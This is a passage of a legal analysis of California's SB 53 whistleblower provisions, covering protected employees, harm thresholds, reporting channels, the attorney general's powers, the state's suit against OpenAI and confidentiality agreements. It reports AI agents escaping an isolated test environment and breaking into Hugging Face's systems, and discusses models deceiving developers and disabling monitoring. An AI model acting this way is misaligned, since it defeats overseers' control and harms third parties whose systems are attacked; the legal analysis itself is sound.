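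The exclusion for public information could cause trouble for an evaluator who finds that a model helps with a pathogen. Her employer might argue that every fact the model gave is in a published paper. Her best reply is the Assembly committee's distinction between a search engine, which can point to information, and a frontier model, which can combine it and guide the user through the work.

The chapter refers to foundation models, so the danger she reports may come from a model below the computing threshold if a frontier developer made it. But a foundation model must be general-purpose, which excludes, for example, a specialised tool for designing proteins. The danger must also be to public health or safety, so a purely financial disaster may not qualify, even if it costs well over $1 billion.

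The act has a separate definition of a critical safety incident, which in the Labor Code means any of these events:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that leads to death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

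A second version of this definition applies to the reports that companies must send to the state. It covers only frontier models, and it includes tampering with or stealing the weights only if someone dies or is hurt.

For employees, this list of incidents only determines who is covered. Section 1107.1 protects reports of danger, which an employee can make before anyone is hurt. Some critics misread the list as limiting what employees may report. On that basis, Winshell (2025) concluded in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, that the act doesn't protect employees before harm occurs. When the newspaper asked Wiener about this in November 2025, he said he thought the law protected reports made before or after the harm, a reading that fits the text better.

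A security engineer may be a covered employee because her job is to prevent the theft of model weights, yet the chapter doesn't let her report a risk of theft alone. She would have to show that the theft could lead to a catastrophe, or that poor security breaches the company's framework.

### The definitions applied to difficult cases

Under LawAI's reading of the act, a model that an employee expects to cause 49 deaths is too small a danger to report, but one expected to cause 51 is large enough. The threshold also counts serious injuries, which makes it slightly less arbitrary, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would qualify.

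The act's threshold also depends on how many people an incident could harm, which must be more than 50, rather than on the expected number of victims. A one in a thousand chance of 49,000 deaths has an expected toll of 49 but could still be a catastrophic risk if a court considered a chance that small to be material. An accident that was almost certain to happen but could hurt at most 49 people would not qualify.

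Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that employees would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The act requires only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. LawAI argues more carefully that employees may keep quiet because AI risks are too new and uncertain for them to estimate the harm. For example, an evaluator who can't tell whether 30 or 300 people would be hurt has good reason to hesitate.

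Harm spread over several incidents is harder to report because the act's threshold applies to a single incident. If a model helped hundreds of unconnected people each poison someone, the total could far exceed 50 deaths, but no single incident would. LawAI lists this requirement among the act's main limits. But the act doesn't define an incident, so an employee could argue that a model's attack on 60 hospitals in one week was a single one.

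The act covers cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to attack a power grid, choosing the targets and approving each step. A covered employee who foresees this can't report it as a catastrophic risk, however many people might die. Expert help with a biological weapon, by contrast, counts even when a person asks for it. It is less clear whether the act covers an attack that the model plans and carries out by itself after a single instruction from a person. The employee would have a decent argument that it does, because one instruction may not amount to meaningful supervision.

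An employee who foresaw the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems could have described two kinds of conduct the act covers, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading control. To be protected for reporting it as a danger that broke no law, she would also have needed reason to believe that such an escape could reach the act's threshold of harm.

A model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception is easier to report, because this is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. If a model disables its monitoring during ordinary work and hides the fact, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must tell the state, and any employee can report a failure to do so. The same behaviour during a test of something else, such as coding ability, could also count. Deception during a test designed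 to provoke it isn't an incident, but a covered employee can still report it if it gives her reasonable cause to believe the model poses a catastrophic danger.

### Where a covered employee can report

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. She doesn't have to tell the company first, though New York law usually requires that.

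*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin 2025) criticizes the act for not specifying whether it means California's attorney general or the federal one. It most naturally means California's, because it also requires the attorney general to report to the state legislature. The US attorney general should qualify as a federal authority anyway. The main gap is that the wording of section 1107.1 doesn't cover a California employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to another state's attorney general, such as New York's, although section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported a violation there. Both Luskin and LawAI doubt whether a member of Congress is a federal authority.

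LawAI also points out that the list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies send their incident reports there. An employee can report a violation to that office under section 1102.5, but it is safer to report a danger that breaks no law to the attorney general. Inside the company, a member of the legal department may be neither her superior nor a covered employee, and then the chapter doesn't clearly protect what she tells him about such a danger.

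### Notice and the anonymous internal channel

Every frontier developer must give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. It can either display a notice in the workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent one, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have her acknowledge it. Receiving the annual notice is evidence that the company considers an employee covered. An employee who doesn't receive it may still be covered, because the law defines covered employees by their responsibilities.

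Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning and for the board to claim later that it didn't know.

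These duties are narrower than in the version of the bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysed in April 2025. That version required notice and an internal channel for all employees, so summaries that apply either requirement to the whole workforce describe the earlier bill. Employees who aren't covered may not be able to use the channel. If they can, LawAI expects section 1102.5 to protect them when they report violations through it.

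Companies may also be able to work out who sent an anonymous report. LawAI notes that the act doesn't expressly forbid them from looking for the author, and that limiting the anonymous channel to covered employees leaves fewer people to suspect. A detailed report about one experiment might point to only three or four people.

The act also uses two standards of belief. A covered employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that there is a danger or violation. She is protected from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that an engineer who honestly misinterprets a single strange result can therefore use the channel, but may have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies her and fires her.

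Letting people raise weak concerns internally makes sense because colleagues can check them quickly, but the act should then protect the people who do so. Some summaries obscure this problem. Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, for example, gives good faith as the standard for protection from retaliation, so an employee who relied on it could overestimate her protection.

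### How the bill became narrower

The California Legislature's text of 27 February 2025 gave the new rights to every employee of a covered developer. It counted as employees corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on the relevant risks. It included cyberattacks whether or not a person directed them, and it didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to the bill in April. The Assembly Judiciary Committee had passed the bill by 12 votes to 0 by July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that still protected contractors.

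The main cuts came between 2 and 5 September, when amendments limited the protections to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The Assembly committee lists the removal of contractors among several changes "to address opposition concerns". Others reduced the number of violations employees could report. For instance, legislators excused developers' false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm.

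Some changes between February and September weakened the bill, but others strengthened it. The threshold fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. The only violations the February text mentioned were false or misleading statements about the management of critical risks, whereas the final act covers every breach of the transparency rules. It also bans contracts that prevent protected reports.

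The evidence points to industry pressure for the cuts, but it doesn't show which company or group proposed limiting the protections to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the damage insiders might do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's office acknowledged discussions with TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, and said that Anthropic, which supported the bill, had given technical assistance. But Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from interested groups but no direct communications with his staff.

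The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association still objected to the chapter after the amendments. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they argued that existing law already protected AI employees and tied that protection to illegal acts, which gave everyone a clear standard. They thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a field in which researchers often disagree about what is risky. They also wrongly cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a law that protects reports of danger to public health or safety.

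### Whether the narrow scope is justified

Two main arguments support limiting who is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI, which is otherwise critical of the limit, accepts that the people responsible for safety incidents are probably best placed to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Gandhi argues that if too many people can claim protection, more of them will misuse it, and companies will have more reason to fear for their trade secrets and reputations.

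The argument for excluding some employees to prevent leaks is weaker than it sounds. The chapter protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not to the press. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Covered employees, such as safety evaluators, often have the most sensitive information, so excluding their colleagues reduces the number of possible reports but does little to keep the most valuable secrets out of them.

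The argument about quality is stronger, since a software engineer may not know about the safeguards another team has built around a dangerous capability. But an employee already needs reasonable cause to believe the danger is real, which should screen out most uninformed reports. The limit also excludes people who know things the safety team doesn't, such as an engineer whose manager tells her to switch off a safeguard after the evaluators have approved a model.

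Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways are broader than SB 53, protecting contractors as well as employees who report safety hazards, according to a comparison by the San Francisco Public Press. This weakens the trade associations' complaint that SB 53 creates a special rule for one industry.

Neither argument explains why the act leaves out external evaluators. Ganz and Koch consider them the best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives as a developer's own staff. Both campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, but the argument about better-informed reports supports them here. A specialist hired by a developer to test a model for biological weapons risk may understand the danger better than most covered employees. But if she is an independent contractor and finds a danger that breaks no law, section 1107.1 doesn't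 protect her when she reports it to the attorney general.

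## What the attorney general can do with a report

When an employee reports a dangerous AI model to California's attorney general, the attorney general may investigate the company, sue it, pass the report to another authority or do nothing. The employee has no right to an investigation, or even to a reply. SB 53 requires large developers to send monthly updates to people who report through their internal channels, but it places no similar duty on the state.

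### How a report reaches the office

Section 1107.1, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, lets covered employees report through a telephone hotline that the attorney general runs under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code. The legislature created the hotline in 2003 for people who know of possible violations of state or federal law, or of a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 opened it to reports of catastrophic dangers that involve no violation of law, but only from covered employees.

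The attorney general must refer hotline calls to the "appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. A report that a company has broken SB 53 would presumably stay in the office, since only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties. A report of a danger that breaks no law is harder to refer, because no California agency has the job of deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. Someone in the office would have to choose who should look at it.

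During the initial review, the attorney general and any agency that receives the referral must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential. Section 1102.7 does not expressly guarantee confidentiality after that review.

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee's disclosure to the attorney general by any method, so employees can call the hotline, write a letter or fill in the form on the office's website. Writing is probably better for a technical warning, because whoever answers the phone may not be able to follow a description of a test result, and a written report gives the employee an exact record of what she disclosed.

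### Who else may see the report

A covered employee's report under SB 53 is exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist, a competitor or the employee's own company can't get it just by filing a records request. This exemption doesn't cover reports from other employees, but an older one in the Act covers complaints to the attorney general and records of the office's investigations.

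The exemption lets the office refuse a public records request, but a company that the state has sued can still ask for the report in the lawsuit. California's Evidence Code lets the state withhold the identity of someone who reported a suspected violation of law if the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure. A report about a danger that breaks no law doesn't fit that rule well, so the state would have to rely on a broader privilege for information that officials received in confidence. Under that privilege, a judge usually also has to weigh the two needs.

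The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may also send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but they may still send the report after considering them. SB 53 doesn't require them to record their reasons, or to tell the developer or the employee.

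Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Sending the details to federal biosecurity specialists would probably make the public safer, but sending them to all 120 members of the Legislature could spread the instructions. The office could send the specialists everything and the legislators a short summary, and the rule seems to call for this kind of judgement.

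SB 53 doesn't list the employee's confidentiality among the risks for officials to consider when they share a report. Careful officials would remove her name, and perhaps details that could identify her, but the law doesn't require them to. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature and federal agencies follow different records laws, so what the public can obtain may depend on where the report has been sent.

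SB 53 protects employees better in the annual report that the attorney general must send to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027. The report contains anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only two or three employees have come forward, the office may have to say very little, because even the subject of a report could identify its author. Still, the first edition should give the public some idea of whether employees are using the law at all.

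### Demanding records from the company

The attorney general can use an employee's report to decide what evidence to demand from the company. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate subjects within their jurisdiction, subpoena documents and testimony, and send companies written questions. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply.

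The attorney general's office doesn't need proof of a violation before it investigates. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation, or just because it wants assurance that there is none. A subpoena must still concern something the agency has authority to investigate, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. An evaluator's account of an alarming test could therefore justify a subpoena even if she can't name a law her company has broken. The office might investigate, for example, whether the company's public statements about the model are consistent with the test result.

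An official who improperly reveals confidential business information obtained through one of these subpoenas commits a misdemeanour. The attorney general's office can use the information in court, but the company can ask the judge to seal it.

A covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 shouldn't expect to hear whether the attorney general is investigating, and may wait months without knowing whether anyone has read her report. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law. When Fortune (2026) asked the attorney general's office about the claim, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

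### Penalties and lawsuits

Three bodies of law give the attorney general most of the office's power over a frontier developer.

| Law | What the attorney general has to show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large frontier developer made a prohibited false statement, broke its own framework, or failed to publish a required document or report an incident | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |
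| Unfair Competition Law | A business engaged in an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice | An injunction, the return of money, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | The defendant created or contributed to a condition that harms health or interferes with property and affects a considerable number of people | An order to end the nuisance or pay to repair it |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies it applies to. For a developer just above the act's $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act also doesn't expressly allow a court to order a company to stop what it is doing.

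The Unfair Competition Law has a much lower maximum penalty per violation, but the total can be very large when courts count many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each deceptive communication as a separate violation and imposed a $1,250 penalty for each. A court could count violations the same way if an AI company repeated a false safety claim to millions of users.

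The attorney general could also cite a breach of SB 53 in a suit under the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an injunction, because a violation of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" business practice. This may matter most for frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, because SB 53's rules on false statements and incident reports bind them too, but its penalties apply only to large developers. A company might argue that the legislature chose to spare smaller developers, but SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

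### What the office can do about a lawful danger

SB 53 does not let the attorney general stop a company from releasing a model merely because it is dangerous. Its civil penalties are for breaches of its transparency rules. If a developer has published everything the act requires, has followed its own framework and hasn't lied, the attorney general can't sue it under the act, even if a covered employee sends strong evidence that the model could kill thousands of people.

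The other two laws give the office more room to act. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can issue an injunction against a business that "proposes to engage" in an unfair practice, so the attorney general can seek one before the model is released. The state would have to persuade a judge that releasing the model is unfair even though no specific law forbids it. Such a case is hard to win quickly, and a judge might hesitate to block a major product based on one team's test results.

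The office would probably start with less drastic steps. It could question the company, and a company that has publicly promised safety may delay a release rather than explain an alarming test under subpoena. The office could also send the report to a federal agency with specialists in that danger, or use what it has learned to ask for new laws.

The attorney general may have another way to act on a report about OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, describes a binding agreement that Attorney General Rob Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement commits OpenAI to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI released a model without the committee's review, Bonta could rely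 on the agreement even if no statute forbade the release. Other developers have no such obligation unless they make similar agreements.

### The Office of Emergency Services

The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters, separately handles incident reports and large developers' summaries of internal risks under SB 53. It must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. From 2027, it must send the Legislature and the Governor its own anonymised annual summary of incidents.

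If the Office of Emergency Services suspects that a developer has hidden an incident, it has to ask the attorney general to sue. A whistleblower, such as an evaluator, might tell the attorney general about an incident that her company never reported, and the attorney general could then check with the Office of Emergency Services. The act permits the two offices to pass reports to appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't require them to compare what they receive.

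### California's case against OpenAI

The first major test of these powers came from an incident that was already public. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability to reach its servers, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

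California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the end of that month. In a press release about the subpoena, he asked anyone with information about the incident "or any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to contact his office. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls this the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

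California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. If he is right, people inside the company could have seen evidence of the danger well before Hugging Face did.

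IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's two claims. The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges under public nuisance law that unsafe testing could harm companies, government bodies and people online more than it benefits society. It wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

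The nuisance claim is the more ambitious of the two. The state can base part of its case on harm that has already happened, because agents broke into real systems, but it is also asking the court to treat the continuing risk from OpenAI's testing as part of the nuisance. If the court agrees, the attorney general will have a stronger basis for acting on warnings about unsafe testing at other companies before anything escapes.

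The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still cite breaches of SB 53 as unlawful practices under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Those two allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on false statements and published frameworks.

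The state has plausible reasons not to base the case on SB 53's own penalties. It would have to connect OpenAI's statements or policies to the act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack on that ground. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state ask for an injunction, which Bonta would need to change how OpenAI tests its models.

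The same gap may explain why the scale of the problem is so unclear. The complaint alleges that OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office more than 80 cases in which agents slipped out of its control during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of these incidents.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

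#### What insiders contributed

Much of the factual account in the complaint's introduction comes from OpenAI's own statements and from incidents that OpenAI or outside parties had identified. The complaint doesn't attribute its opening allegations to a confidential informant. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but it doesn't present the warning as a report to the attorney general. The case shows that the attorney general is willing to sue a frontier developer, but it isn't evidence that whistleblower reports lead to lawsuits.

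Bonta still wants such reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* says his office repeated its call for information on the day it sued. An insider could help with what the office says it lacks by explaining which of the 80 events were serious and which internal records describe them.

Bonta's invitation doesn't change who has legal protection. He asked for information about "risks", but an OpenAI employee outside the safety team is protected under section 1102.5 only if she reasonably suspects a violation. The lawsuit may help her show that her suspicion is reasonable. In *Contreras*, advice from an official helped make a worker's mistaken belief reasonable. An employee who reports testing similar to what Bonta describes can point out that the state's chief lawyer has told a court it is illegal. That argument would be weaker if a judge had already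 rejected Bonta's theory when she reported.

Other attorneys general have asked OpenAI to protect its staff. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint letter demanding that the company ensure employees don't suffer retaliation for reporting "unlawful or harmful conduct". The phrase "or harmful" would cover many dangers that are legal, but the letter can't give employees a right to sue if OpenAI ignores it.

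### New York's invitation to insiders

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. In her alert, she named no company or investigation and invited anyone with relevant inside knowledge to come forward. Workers can use her office's secure whistleblower portal without giving their names.

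James, New York's attorney general, can already sue over some of what employees might report. The state's Executive Law lets her act against businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law, and her office says this authority can extend to violations of federal law. From 1 January 2027 she will also be able to enforce the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, which will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

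An anonymous employee may still be easy to identify if the attorney general's subpoena asks about a test result that only a few people saw. Anonymity also makes it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions, unless she keeps checking for messages or leaves a way to reach her.

James's invitation also doesn't remove the notice rule in section 740, which usually requires an employee to raise a problem with a supervisor before taking it to a public body. The exception for helping an existing investigation may not apply to someone who answers a general alert. An employee who does exactly what James asked could therefore still give her employer an argument against her retaliation claim.

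### Whether the state can judge a technical report

The attorney general needs people with enough technical knowledge to assess a report about a dangerous model and check the company's response. A lawyer can read the payslips that come with a wage complaint, but a report about a model may depend on whether the evaluator chose a fair test, whether safeguards would have blocked the output and how much a novice could do with it. Companies will have specialists who can explain why the result is less worrying than it looks.

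The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a report on putting SB 53 into practice six days before California sued OpenAI. The report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. It supports this approach but argues that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI systems and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the report, how the state sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how it manages risk for years.

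SB 53 gives the state few tools for verifying employees' reports. It doesn't let officials test a model or inspect a laboratory. It creates no technical unit in the attorney general's office and sets aside no money for this work. The office can hire outside experts, but that would expose the company's secrets to more people, and many of the best-qualified experts have worked for AI developers or hope to.

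The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the field is. Since working on the report, one member of its writing group has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. California can evidently recruit some people with the right background, but it competes with companies that can pay them far more.

The OpenAI case shows that the attorney general's office can handle a complicated AI matter when the facts are partly public. The complaint lists eight of the office's lawyers besides Bonta, and the office filed it about four months after the attack. By then OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on what its agents had done. If an employee warned about an unreleased model, the office would have no such reports, only that employee's account, the company's denial and perhaps a few weeks before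 the release.

An evaluator can help the attorney general's office by explaining what the test measured, when the team ran it, who received the results and which internal records would confirm her account. The office could then demand those specific records from the company, and the evaluator might not have to hand over confidential files herself.

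## Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

An employee who tells the attorney general over the phone how a model got past its safeguards may disclose a trade secret, even if she hands over no files. The law against retaliation may stop the company from firing her for the call. Whether the company can sue her depends on her contract, trade secret law, and a federal immunity for people who report lawbreaking.

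### What a developer may keep secret

In California, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, according to ALFA International, a network of law firms. Training methods are the clearest example at an AI company, since a rival that learned them could save months of work. Details of an unfixed security flaw may qualify too, because they can reveal how the company's systems work.

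An evaluation report is harder to classify. It usually describes the company's test methods and shows what an unreleased model can do, and a competitor could profit from both. But if the report found that the model gave usable help with a pathogen, the company may want to hide that result mainly because it is embarrassing. An employee could argue that avoiding embarrassment isn't the kind of economic value the law protects. Relying on that argument would be risky, because a court would probably rule on it only after the company had sued her.

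A non-disclosure agreement typically covers all of a company's confidential information, not only its trade secrets, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential. Companies may lawfully use such agreements to keep technical information from competitors, journalists and the public. To protect that interest, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they must publish. But the act's text, reproduced in AGORA, requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. An employee who knows that a redaction hides something important can therefore tell the attorney general's office what to ask for.

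### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

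An OpenAI separation letter quoted by Vox (reposted by mhlakhani, 2024) required employees with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Gizmodo reported that OpenAI gave some employees only a week to accept the terms or forfeit their equity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents with his signature that, in Gizmodo's view, suggest he did know.

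OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but the sums at stake made it a strong deterrent. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it coming from equity. Because employees earn equity over several years and can sell it only at certain times, the equity they have not yet received or sold may be worth several times their annual salary.

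These agreements mostly threatened public critics. They could also deter someone from writing to a regulator, because a broad promise not to criticise the company has no obvious exception for criticising it to an official.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers made that argument to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates the sale of investments. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that their lawyer's letter, dated 1 July 2024, asked the agency to act against agreements that discourage employees or investors from raising concerns with regulators. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that OpenAI had barred employees from telling the agency about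 securities violations and made them give up any right to a whistleblower award.

The complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to contact the commission about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule just by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau and colleagues explain that the commission doesn't have to show that the agreement stopped a particular employee from reporting. The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023, the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 to settle the commission's charge that its separation agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards.

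Whistleblower Network News reported that the whistleblowers' lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which requires employers to tell workers about its immunity for confidential reports. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the complaint a month later in a letter to Altman, writing that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to government regulators.

Rule 21F-17 would give little protection to an employee who wants to tell California's attorney general that a model is dangerous, because it covers only communications with the Securities and Exchange Commission about securities law. She would need a state law that limits what her contract can forbid.

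### California's bans on silencing contracts

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure (section 1107.1(a)). Protected disclosures include reports of a catastrophic danger even when no law has been broken. Because the ban covers enforcement, a developer can't use an agreement that an employee signed in 2023 to block a report she makes now.

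Section 1107.1(b) also prohibits a developer from entering into a contract that stops a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5, such as a report of fraud. This ban doesn't expressly cover the enforcement of existing contracts, so an employee with an older contract would have to rely on section 1102.5 itself, which forbids policies that prevent such reports, and on the general rule that courts won't enforce agreements that defeat public policy. Employees outside the safety team would have to rely on the same protections no matter when they signed, because section 1107.1 protects only covered employees.

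Another weakness is the word "prevents". A contract might forbid the disclosure of any confidential information "except as permitted by law". A lawyer would know that this allows a report to the attorney general, but an engineer might not. Gitau and colleagues make a similar criticism of the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would make such agreements unenforceable against a protected disclosure. They argue that this helps only people who know their rights and will take the risk, while a larger group stays silent because they believe, correctly or not, that their contract binds them. They recommend a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 that would cover any agreement an employee could reasonably understand as restricting a report. SB 53 doesn't go that far, although it requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, which should reduce the confusion. SB 53's civil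 penalties of up to $1 million don't apply to silencing contracts, so companies also risk less by using them.

None of these rules gives former employees a general right to criticise a company in public. Under California's Silenced No More Act, separation agreements can't bar people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, but the Act doesn't cover discussion of a dangerous model that breaks no law.

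Companies have promised more than the law requires. In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from their non-disparagement obligations unless those obligations were mutual, and later that year it published its policy on raising concerns, which recognises the right to make protected disclosures. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to keep any such clause secret. These promises matter to people who want to speak publicly, but a company can rewrite its policy, and a promise to tolerate criticism doesn't permit anyone to disclose trade secrets.

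### How the federal immunity works

Trade secret law can apply even when the contract doesn't, so an employee also needs protection from trade secret claims. Congress provided some in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue for trade secret theft in federal court. Under section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an individual isn't liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret if the disclosure meets three conditions:

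- she makes it "in confidence"
- she makes it to an attorney or, "directly or indirectly", to an official at any level of government
- she makes it "solely" to report or investigate something she suspects is against the law

The immunity comes from an amendment by Senators Leahy and Grassley. Before 2016, federal law had a narrower exception for reports to a government body with lawful authority over the suspected violation. The amendment removed that condition, so an employee keeps the immunity if she tells California's attorney general about a violation that only a federal agency can prosecute. The amendment also protected disclosures to attorneys and made the immunity override state trade secret law.

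The immunity protects more people than SB 53's ban on retaliation. It applies to any "individual", so an independent contractor who tests a model for dangerous capabilities can use it even though section 1107.1 doesn't protect her job. The immunity covers criminal as well as civil liability, but only under trade secret law.

The statute doesn't define "in confidence". An employee who sends a letter marked confidential to the attorney general's office should meet this condition. If she sends a copy to a journalist, she loses the immunity for that copy, and the company will probably cite it as evidence that she had another purpose in writing to the attorney general. The word "indirectly" suggests that she can send the information through someone else, such as a lawyer, but it is less certain that she can use an advocacy group with no duty of confidentiality.

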